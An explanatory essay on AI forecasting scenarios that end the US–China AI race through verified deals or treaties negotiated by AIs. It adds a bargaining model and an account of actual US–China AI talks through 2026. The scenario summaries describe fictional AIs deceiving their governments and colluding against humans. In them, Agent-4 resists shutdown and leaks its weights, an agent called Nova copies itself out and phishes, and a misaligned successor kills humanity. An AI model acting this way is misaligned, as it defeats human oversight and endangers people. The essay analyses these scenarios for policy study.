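# How AI scenarios settle the US–China rivalry: deals, verification and treaties negotiated by AI

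## Four ways scenarios end the race

An AI scenario is a dated narrative of how artificial intelligence might develop and how governments, companies and the public might respond. It describes events month by month or year by year as if they had happened, so its writers have to decide who acts at each step, how, and with what result. Several recent scenarios focus on the rivalry between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and conclude with a settlement that ends or suspends the race without outright victory for either side. In some, officials sign an agreement and send inspectors. In others, the two countries' AI systems write the treaty, and some of the people who approve it never learn its real terms.

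### A forecast and a recommendation

Most of these scenarios come from the AI Futures Project, a small organisation led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China, as both automate AI research and lose control of the resulting systems. Its authors started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, writing one period at a time until they reached an ending, and they scrapped the draft and started over many times. This process produced the race ending, in which humanity dies. They then wrote a second branch from the same premises, the slowdown ending, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome.

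The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors: Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, who had all worked on *AI 2027*, and the newcomers Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. The blogger Scott Alexander, the fifth author of *AI 2027*, wrote some passages but did not sign the work as a whole. He described the plan at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

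*AI 2027* is a forecast and endorses neither of its endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the slowdown ending their best guess at how people might muddle through with luck, and they think it makes optimistic assumptions about the technical problem of controlling AI. They later explained that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for superhuman AI when the scenario came out, but that their median forecast was a later year. *AI 2027* also warns that its uncertainty grows sharply for events after 2026, and that guessing the strategy of an AI cleverer than any human is like predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. Both of the scenario's treaties come after 2026, so they are best read as examples of how such a treaty could work, with little weight given to their dates.

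*AI 2040*, by contrast, is a recommendation. In its scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task, would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but they act and delay it until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario assumes that the American government makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would, including by cheating when cheating would benefit it.

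The authors do not expect this to happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), presenting an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, give the authors' odds as 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports individual estimates of 3–15%, and the authors' own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal collapses or suffers serious damage within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political transformation that the policy needs. This is a fair objection to citing Plan A as evidence that a deal is likely. It has less force against the narrower use of asking whether the parts of a deal would work once two governments had decided to attempt one.

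### Why neither side slows down alone

In the scenarios, AI progress depends on compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI. Compute can be measured in arithmetic operations, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ of them. It can also be measured in chips, usually expressed as H100-equivalents, after a standard AI chip from the American firm Nvidia. In late 2025, OpenBrain's fictional network of data centres holds 2.5 million H100-equivalents and draws two gigawatts of power. Compute on this scale requires physical hardware that is expensive and hard to hide, and only a handful of companies can design or manufacture the chips. Nearly every settlement therefore works through chips rather than through software or the movements of researchers.

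The danger of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, makes a settlement attractive. Developers can train a model on written principles, but they cannot yet look inside it to confirm that the training worked. A model that has adopted the principles and one that follows them for now, as a means to another end, may behave identically in every test. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is the second kind of model, and it does most of OpenBrain's research.

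A company or country that suspected its own AI of this would want time to investigate, which it doesn't have in a race. AI 2027 expresses the speed of AI-assisted research as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 70, which Agent-4 reaches, a week yields as much progress in algorithms as 70 weeks of unassisted work. Safer-1, the more transparent model that replaces Agent-4 in the slowdown ending, manages about 20. If a rival were still running at 70, OpenBrain would fall behind it by about 50 weeks of unassisted research for each week it used the safer model. OpenBrain does lose its lead by switching. DeepCent, its Chinese rival, suspects that its own model has the same fault as Agent-4, but sees no way to slow down without falling further behind, and settles for a quick fix that it hopes will work.

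The US and China may each prefer that both slow down rather than both race, yet still race because the worst outcome for each is to slow down while the other does not. Planned Obsolescence, a blog that covers AI, therefore describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

A promise alone would not remove that worry, so the parties need verification, a way to check that others are keeping an agreement without trusting their word. Kokotajlo and colleagues list options ranging from spies and satellites, through inspectors who confirm that chips are switched off, to hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or attached to a chip that report or restrict what it does.

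The scenarios also simplify the politics. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that *AI 2027* became a projection for the whole world because AI becomes so important in it that everything else "gets steamrolled". Europe, Russia and India appear mostly as onlookers, while the US and China do the bargaining.

The four settlements below run from the one that asks most of human officials to the one that asks most of machines.

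### A verified deal between governments

Plan A begins in the late 2020s, when a run of alarming AI advances convinces the US government that events are out of its control. The president proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts because it also fears moving too fast and, since it is behind, would do better with an enforced tie than it can expect to do in the race. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its compute before the whole world stops training new models during a long negotiation. Training then resumes under a rule of "total research transparency", which requires the leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. The companies keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to themselves.

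Old and new chips go into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may enter. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, each country regulates its own companies and everyone else can check. There is no world regulator. Kokotajlo compares the daily work to the wartime coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact while still spying on one another. Under what the scenario calls "mutually assured compute destruction", the two powers also put their new data centres within reach of each other's forces, so that each side would lose its chips if the deal broke down.

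The deal slows AI progress rather than freezing it. From the early 2030s both governments raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they halt at AIs roughly as able as the best human experts, and set very large numbers of them to work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. Society still changes quickly, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, while a citizens' dividend supports the rest. The plan does not make the halt permanent, because treaties eventually lapse and a covert project on undeclared chips becomes more dangerous the longer it runs. However, the halt can continue if alignment is still unsolved when it is due to end.

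In Plan A, once researchers are confident that they have solved alignment, around 2040, humans give AIs the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons but keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. AIs therefore end up guaranteeing the peace even in the settlement that humans negotiate. Plan A differs from the other scenarios in that humans carry out inspections for more than a decade before any AI receives that authority. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% if the plan goes ahead.

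The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a more limited deal between governments in *The future of AI*. Its five scenarios are meant to show how different assumptions lead to different policy problems, not to predict a single outcome. In the scenario titled "Diplomacy", an AI agent named Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mainly by phishing and draining cryptocurrency wallets, before its developer shuts it down. Although the sum is trivial, the incident moves AI safety to the top of diplomatic agendas. In February 2029 the most cautious American company announces that it can no longer release its newest model safely, and calls for a ban on models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally.

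The American and Chinese presidents, talking over a hotline set up after the Nova affair, stop short of halting AI development because the technology for verifying a halt is immature and neither will risk falling behind. They agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public, tighten data-centre security, and ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, about fifty times the figure for GPT-4. This barely counts as a settlement, since it keeps dangerous models away from terrorists but lets the race continue inside the companies. By 2032, the scenario leads either to a global licensing regime that makes AI safe and widely useful but lets a few licensed firms corner the market, or to a breakdown of trust in which AI safety becomes a new source of conflict between the great powers.

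### A joint project or agency

Governments could also go further than mutual inspection and build a shared institution. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, diplomats consider two versions in December 2027. One would merge the two countries' research into a single international project, modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first global satellite network. The other is a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. By then, both countries have already worked on the technology for enforcement.

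The talks produce nothing, mainly for political reasons, and the United States tightens its export controls instead. In "Diplomacy", governments plan a United Nations monitoring agency after the Nova incident, but they argue over whether to found a new body or enlarge the existing atomic agency, and they have no working institution when the 2029 crisis arrives. A joint institution is the only kind of settlement here that the two rivals don't achieve in any scenario. Even Plan A, the most ambitious of the human-made deals, leaves regulation to national governments.

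### A treaty negotiated by AIs, one of them loyal

In the slowdown ending, the committee that oversees OpenBrain votes six to four in late 2027 to slow down and examine Agent-4. Researchers question isolated copies of the model, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut it down. They then build a series of more transparent successors, and the government merges the leading American projects to make up for lost time. When one of those successors, Safer-3, presents the president with a choice between racing for victory and making a deal, he chooses to race. By April 2028 the United States has Safer-4, which is superintelligent and, as far as anyone can tell, loyal. China has DeepCent-2, which is disloyal and hides it.

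The two AIs reach a settlement in July 2028. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources of outer space, and Safer-4 agrees to terms that reflect America's greater strength. The AIs also draft a public peace treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want. They design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both the public and the secret terms, and it runs on chips that can run nothing else. From August, the two countries replace their old chips at the same pace, under international monitoring.

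Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, but DeepCent-2 gives Beijing only the public version. Tensions ease, the treaty is hugely popular in both countries, and the vice president wins the November election. In 2030 pro-democracy protests break out in China. The government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests, and a bloodless coup follows. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but answers to the United States.

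This is a good result for most people in the story, but it depended on Safer-4 being loyal. Its developers had only one attempt at making it so, and they relied on safety tests that AIs had mostly written. A small committee of executives and officials controls the American AIs, and Kokotajlo and colleagues find it plausible that its members hand that power back to democratic institutions, but also that they keep it for good.

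The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes two main changes to the set-up of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when humans move to shut it down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, allies with the Chinese model Deep-2, and later spreads its weights across the internet. More than a dozen governments then begin to use it. On 4 December 2027 Iranian drones strike an American-owned data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China hint at nuclear retaliation if the United States does not halt its AI development.

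Agent-4 and Deep-2 then offer Elara-3, the loyal American AI, a quarter of outer space to hold on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 would get half and Agent-4 the other quarter. The governments sign an arms control treaty by the end of the year, but only top American officials know about the division of space. The special chips take most of a year to manufacture, so the treaty starts with cruder measures. Operators shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast cables between the chips that stay on, while foreign inspectors watch. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI progress. Humanity survives and prospers, but it loses three quarters of the space it could have had.

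The return of Consensus-1 is weak evidence that rival AIs would naturally arrive at such a device. The story's author took the idea from *AI 2027*, then tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations. Both had problems, and the author does not know whether these came from a lack of imagination or a real feature of the situation. Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but added that similar things happen quite often in the war games the group runs.

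### A treaty between two misaligned AIs

In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and within months Agent-5 is advising most senior American officials. During 2028, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, which is misaligned in a somewhat different way, reach an understanding to support each other's interests against the humans. Each AI then persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm rapidly.

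In 2029 the two governments agree to end the race, after much debate in which AIs assist. The AIs propose the central term, which is that a jointly designed successor, again called Consensus-1, will replace them both and act in the interests of both nations. International monitors watch as the old systems are replaced. But the compromise is between the two AIs, and Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both. For some months life is better than ever, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons and kills nearly everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors.

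Until that point, most people alive at the time would find it very hard to tell the two endings of *AI 2027* apart. Both have a popular peace treaty, a monitored replacement of chips, and an economic boom that the scenario describes in almost the same sentences. China's leaders are deceived in both. Inspectors can confirm that the new chips have replaced the old ones, but not that Consensus-1 has the goals its designers announced. The outcome for humanity depends on whether at least one of the negotiating AIs was loyal, which developers would have to settle before negotiations began.

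| Scenario | Who negotiates | What is verified | Who enforces | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The US and Chinese governments | Where chips are and what declared data centres do with them | Each government over its own firms; each side can destroy the other's compute | Alignment solved; superintelligence in 2040 |
| "Diplomacy" | The two presidents, by hotline | Limits on public release; development inside companies continues | Each government over its own firms | By 2032, either a licensing regime or a breakdown of trust |
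| *AI 2027*, joint project or agency | Diplomats | Nothing, as the talks fail | Nobody | Dropped in December 2027; the race goes on |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Safer-4 (loyal) and DeepCent-2 (misaligned); governments approve the public version | Replacement of old chips with treaty-only chips | Consensus-1 | Coup in China in 2030; world government under US control |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Elara-3 (loyal), Agent-4 and Deep-2 (both misaligned); governments sign the public version | Shutdown of about 90% of AI compute, then server workloads, then new chips | Inspectors at first, then Consensus-1 | Humanity survives with a quarter of outer space |
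| *AI 2027*, race ending | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 (both misaligned); governments approve | Replacement of the old AIs and their chips | Consensus-1 | Human extinction in mid-2030 |

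## Why each side would accept or refuse a deal

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the American and Chinese governments miss several chances to reach a deal before their AIs make one for them. In August 2027, American officials ask whether the two countries could halt research together if an AI went rogue, and how anyone would monitor the halt, but Washington prefers measures that increase its own lead. China has good reason to want a treaty. It is two months behind and has about 10% of the world's compute, against 70% for American companies. Its AIs speed up research tenfold, while OpenBrain's speed it up 25-fold. But China's approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere".

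By December, in the slowdown ending, the two countries' AIs are about equally capable, because OpenBrain gave up its lead when it replaced Agent-4. However, OpenBrain has bought most of the compute of its American competitors and now has five times as much as DeepCent. Chinese leaders fear that the US will build a lead they can never close. They want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if the US refuses. Diplomats debate whether to do nothing, go to war, pause AI development, merge the two countries' research, or found an international regulator, and they end up doing nothing.

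Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the main problem is "not technical but political", because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the monitoring technology to expose a dishonest partner, whatever its engineers think. This distrust is at least partly technical, since better-tested equipment might have changed some minds. When the president chooses to race two months later, he hopes that China will not fight, or that the two sides can make a deal before a war turns nuclear.

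### A model of the bargain

Political scientists have a standard model for disputes like this. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight, when both lose by fighting and could avoid those losses by agreeing in advance on the war's likely result. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and A and B would lose c_A and c_B by fighting, whoever wins. If neither state likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer a peaceful split to war whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

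His example is a dispute over $100. Each side can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with even odds of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each side is certain it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

The same reasoning applies to an AI race. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the scenarios. Let the prize be all the wealth and influence that advanced AI will bring. Suppose both governments believe that racing has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and that if there is no catastrophe, the US has a 70% chance of winning everything.

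Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to the US and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to China. Both will accept any deal that gives the US between 0.56 and 0.76 of the prize, since China needs at least 0.24. The range is 0.20 wide, the same as the chance of catastrophe, because a race destroys that much of the prize on average.

Now suppose the US becomes more confident and puts its chance of winning at 90% and the chance of catastrophe at 5%. It then values racing at 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and demands at least that much. China's beliefs are unchanged, so it will still leave the US no more than 0.76, and no deal is acceptable to both. The table shows other combinations of beliefs.

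| US estimate: US wins / catastrophe | Chinese estimate: US wins / catastrophe | Least the US accepts | Most China leaves the US | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% | 70% / 20% | 0.56 | 0.76 | Yes |
| 90% / 5% | 70% / 20% | 0.855 | 0.76 | No |
| 90% / 20% | 70% / 20% | 0.72 | 0.76 | Yes, narrowly |
| 70% / 5% | 70% / 20% | 0.665 | 0.76 | Yes |
| 90% / 5% | 90% / 5% | 0.855 | 0.905 | Yes |
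| 50% / 20% | 50% / 20% | 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 70% / 20% | 40% / 20% | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

In this model, a deal is possible even when the US is much stronger. If China agrees that the US has a 90% chance of winning and that racing is fairly safe, there is still a deal both sides would accept, although it leaves China with less than 15% of the prize. Talks fail when each side rates its own chances of winning higher than the other side does, and the danger of racing is too small to offset that gap.

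The table's figures are for a deal with no risk of catastrophe, but Kokotajlo gives Plan A a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe. With that risk, the two sides would have only 0.85 to divide. In the table's first case they need 0.56 and 0.24, or 0.80 in total, which leaves 0.05 to bargain over. However, Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo also thinks AIs will more likely than not turn on humans under current conditions. If racing has a 50% chance of catastrophe, it is worth only 0.50 to the two sides together, and a deal with a 15% risk leaves them a surplus of 0.35. Someone who thinks racing is only slightly more dangerous than Plan A should therefore expect hard bargaining over a small surplus.

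### Why the two sides may disagree about the odds

Fearon argues that governments often can't bring their estimates into agreement by sharing information, because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Admitting weakness gets a state worse terms, so its rival discounts whatever it claims. AI projects have plenty of such private information, including unreleased models and secret algorithms.

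The same problem affects warnings about danger. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats tell China in June 2028 that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China hands over the model's weights. The warning is correct, but the US would gain from having the weights even if it weren't, and Chinese leaders suspect a trick.

Fearon also allows that leaders with the same information may reach different conclusions simply because the question is too complicated for them. He suspects that this matters more than secrecy in disagreements about military strength, and it seems likely to matter a great deal for AI. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, drew on interviews with senior national security figures, none of whom felt confident predicting AI's effect on relations between states. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general,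 told the researchers that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". If such confusion is the main obstacle, clearer public evidence about what AI can do could bring a deal closer without either side giving up its secrets.

### The commitment problem

Two governments that agree on their odds of winning a war may still fail to make a deal if one of them will later have both the strength and the incentive to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. A rising power might promise to be moderate once it is strong, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. Its declining rival may prefer to fight now, even if it never expects an attack, because it would otherwise have to accept whatever terms the stronger power later imposes. Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russia's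 army was growing.

Plan A would create this problem for the US because its research transparency and slower pace let Chinese companies catch up. Suppose each side would then have an even chance of winning a race, with the same 20% risk of catastrophe. Racing would be worth 0.40 to the US, and China could use its new strength to push the American share down to that level.

Suppose also that the years before China catches up account for a tenth of the prize and the years afterwards for the rest. Even if China gave the US everything in the early years, the US would end up with 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.46, less than the 0.56 that racing immediately is worth. A deal could still beat racing if China kept its later demands modest, but the US can't guarantee that when it signs.

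Conceding a source of power can have the same effect as growth. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Fearon attributes partly to fear that Stalin would use them to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both governments had wanted to avoid. Algorithms and advanced chips are like those islands because whoever receives them can bargain harder next time.

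Superintelligence might also look like a prize that the two sides cannot divide, because one of them will build it first. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over prizes that seem indivisible are commitment problems too. The two countries could agree to share the benefits of a superintelligence, but the agreement would depend on the country that controlled it keeping its word.

Secret cheating creates another version of the problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. They can't learn to cooperate through repeated dealings, because the first betrayal would kill one of them. Suppose the US would win 85% of the time if it secretly broke an AI deal first, but only 55% of the time if China broke it first. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, the US would cheat unless it got at least 0.68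 of the prize, and China would cheat if the US got more than 0.64, so no division would keep both from cheating.

Verification can make a deal possible when fear of cheating is all that prevents one, because it shortens the head start a cheater could gain. Friedman is right, though, that it cannot produce a deal while one side finds the distribution of benefits unacceptable.

Plan A addresses the catch-up problem with mutually assured compute destruction, so that any new race would start with roughly the compute both sides had before the deal. This works better for hardware than for knowledge, because algorithms that every company has read can't be destroyed. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that techniques the deal bans as too dangerous would also accumulate in public. A country that broke the deal could use them all almost at once. More countries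 and companies would also be able to start a dangerous race than when the deal began.

### Who gains from Plan A

China would accept a deal, the argument goes, because an enforced tie is better than a race it expects to lose. Astral Codex Ten adds that AI would produce a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. In that view, even the slower path brings economic growth far beyond anything in the past, and both sides could become very rich without winning.

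China would also gain the right to check American compliance, because Plan A makes inspection mutual. The AI Futures Project wrote short scenarios for three rival plans in which the US keeps racing, with varying amounts of regulation and sabotage. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that negotiations fail in these scenarios because the US will not let China make such checks.

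Friedman's main objection is that the terms that would attract Beijing would repel Washington. China would gain access to algorithms, time to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, which are the things an American government would least like to give away. If a deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as a way of holding it down by technical means. Larger total gains from a deal wouldn't resolve this conflict, because governments also care about their strength relative to each other. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the US would gain on China by a factor of about nine in a decade. To address this, the plan would restrict AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

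Friedman also doubts that Chinese leaders refuse deals only because they don't yet understand the danger. They might understand it fully and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under an arrangement that exposes their research, limits their military and weakens the Communist Party. He sees obstacles on the American side too. A president who wanted the deal would have to contend with private companies, Congress and the courts, and would need the Senate's consent for a formal treaty. The bargaining model leaves all of this out because it treats each country as a single decision-maker.

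*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, questions whether China would believe it was losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, but notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. The American lead might shrink or prove too short to give the US dominance. Even if it were decisive, a confident and rising China might not recognize that in time. The critique also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes, which would make both governments reluctant to sign.

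In his reply, Kokotajlo conceded that the argument for Chinese acceptance becomes much weaker if China catches up or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he added that the US would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind usually does. This argument holds if both governments notice the change. In the illustration, if both believe the race is even, they can agree on any American share between 0.40 and 0.60. If China thinks it has a 60% chance of winning while the US still puts its own chance at 70%, no share is acceptable to both.

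A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog worried that China might sign a deal in bad faith. The group gives a secret Chinese AI project less than a 10% chance of victory in its scenario, and concludes that China would have no reason to start one. The reader replied that slowing the US down could be worthwhile for China even if the secret project failed.

It is harder to explain why the US would agree while it is ahead. Kokotajlo notes that a leading power has restrained itself before, in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but he thinks the case for restraint is stronger with AI. A superintelligence is more likely than a nuclear weapon to turn on its owner or to help a president become a dictator at home. An American government that took these risks seriously would value winning much less. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match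 the rules. Since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, he expects slowing the US would slow China too.

Friedman would rather begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Fearon's work gives this approach some support. He finds that concessions lead to war only under restrictive conditions, in which even the smallest possible transfer sharply raises one side's chances of winning a war. If the two countries can trade concessions in small enough steps, neither has to take a dangerous risk on the other's good faith. But small steps take time, and in *AI 2027* the balance of power changes within months.

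### Dealing from strength

Many American strategists would prefer to secure a lead before negotiating. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He proposed that once the US was clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal. China would stop competing and accept rules on safety and the spread of the technology, and in return the US would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. He expected China to accept because it would know it could not win.

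Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, also favours a large lead. It argues that the US and its allies could lock in an advantage of 12–24 months by 2028 if they tightened export controls and stopped Chinese companies from using American models' outputs to copy them. According to an analysis it cites, Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks these talks will go best while the US has a large advantage. It warns that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety checks and governments would hesitate to regulate.

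Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would restrict, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its point about close races is still good, and *AI 2027* depicts that pressure on both sides. But a lead provides only limited safety, because whoever is ahead can slow down to be careful only until the other side catches up. Kokotajlo expects aligning superintelligence to take more than a year, and perhaps more than a decade.

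In the bargaining model, a larger lead that both sides recognise gives the US a better share but doesn't widen the range of deals both would accept. It can also make war more likely, because China would be the declining power and would have the motive for early action that Fearon describes. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks call for action in August 2027 against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, and by December their government is considering war. The scenario also illustrates a difficulty with Aschenbrenner's timing, because when the US regains a small lead in early 2028, the president uses it to try to win outright.

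Some proposals rely openly on force. *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025), a RealClearWire opinion article, argues that the US could prevent China from building superintelligence on its own if it had to, and that this threat would back an agreement. If China believed the threat, it would expect to gain less from racing and would accept worse terms. But carrying out the threat would risk the war that a deal is supposed to prevent.

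The drawbacks of using force have led at least one China hawk to take a treaty seriously. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes the reasoning of Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst, in July 2026. Harris wants the US to test powerful models thoroughly before releasing them, which would slow American companies down. He sees only two ways to keep China from exploiting the delay: an enforceable treaty that each side can verify, or "sub-threshold warfare" (hostile acts that stop short of open war). He thinks a verifiable treaty would be very hard to achieve but will probably have to be considered.

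## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to keep talking, to open a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They had not agreed to any limits on AI development. Their published texts are short, and several of the larger claims about what the presidents agreed are based on remarks to television interviewers.

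### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a summit in San Francisco, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI, which led to a meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting created a forum but no obligations. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes it as an exchange of views on the technology's risks and on global governance.

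That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says more broadly that nuclear weapons must always be under human control. The difference matters because militaries could use AI to detect an attack or relay orders while a human still decided whether to launch. Sun Chenghao, who wrote that part of the collection, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He also lists verification and a lack of trust among the obstacles to going further.

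The official dialogue then stalled. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments never put the second round on the agenda, although both spoke of cooperating on AI after their leaders met in Busan later that year.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Neither side published a detailed agenda. On the flight home, Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals.

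Fudan University points out that this framing moves the discussion away from the two states' own conduct. Both governments can oppose terrorists having powerful AI without accepting any limit on their own programmes. Bessent also said the US could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", which is the same argument for dealing from strength that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic make.

The Fudan analysis questions how large that lead is. It cites Stanford University figures that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular benchmark in March 2026, although private investment in AI was about 23 times larger in the US. A benchmark score is a poor measure of who would win a race to superintelligence, but in Fearon's model, two governments that read the same evidence this differently may find no terms that both prefer to racing.

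### The hotline, September 2026

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked other organisations' sites. The same summer, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argued that these events might have created an opening for US–China talks on slowing down.

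Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The same reasoning keeps both countries racing in the scenarios. He was due to discuss AI two weeks later with Chinese officials, who were best placed to say whether China would pause.

Bessent and Chinese officials met in New York on 20 September. According to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026), they discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry described the AI talks as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng is Bessent's counterpart in those consultations, so the people in charge of the AI dialogue were also negotiating tariffs.

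Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match almost word for word. They contain the clearest written commitments in the record: a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

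The American and Chinese texts differ in two ways. The White House promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing promises it "in November 2026". The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, but the Chinese text does not use the term. A treaty would have to define it precisely, because a rule on superintelligence would cover a few future systems in the scenarios' sense of the word but could cover any chatbot in the White House's sense.

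Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what one side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

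### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent outlined his plans for the next round of talks in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and to establish the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the talks were still to come.

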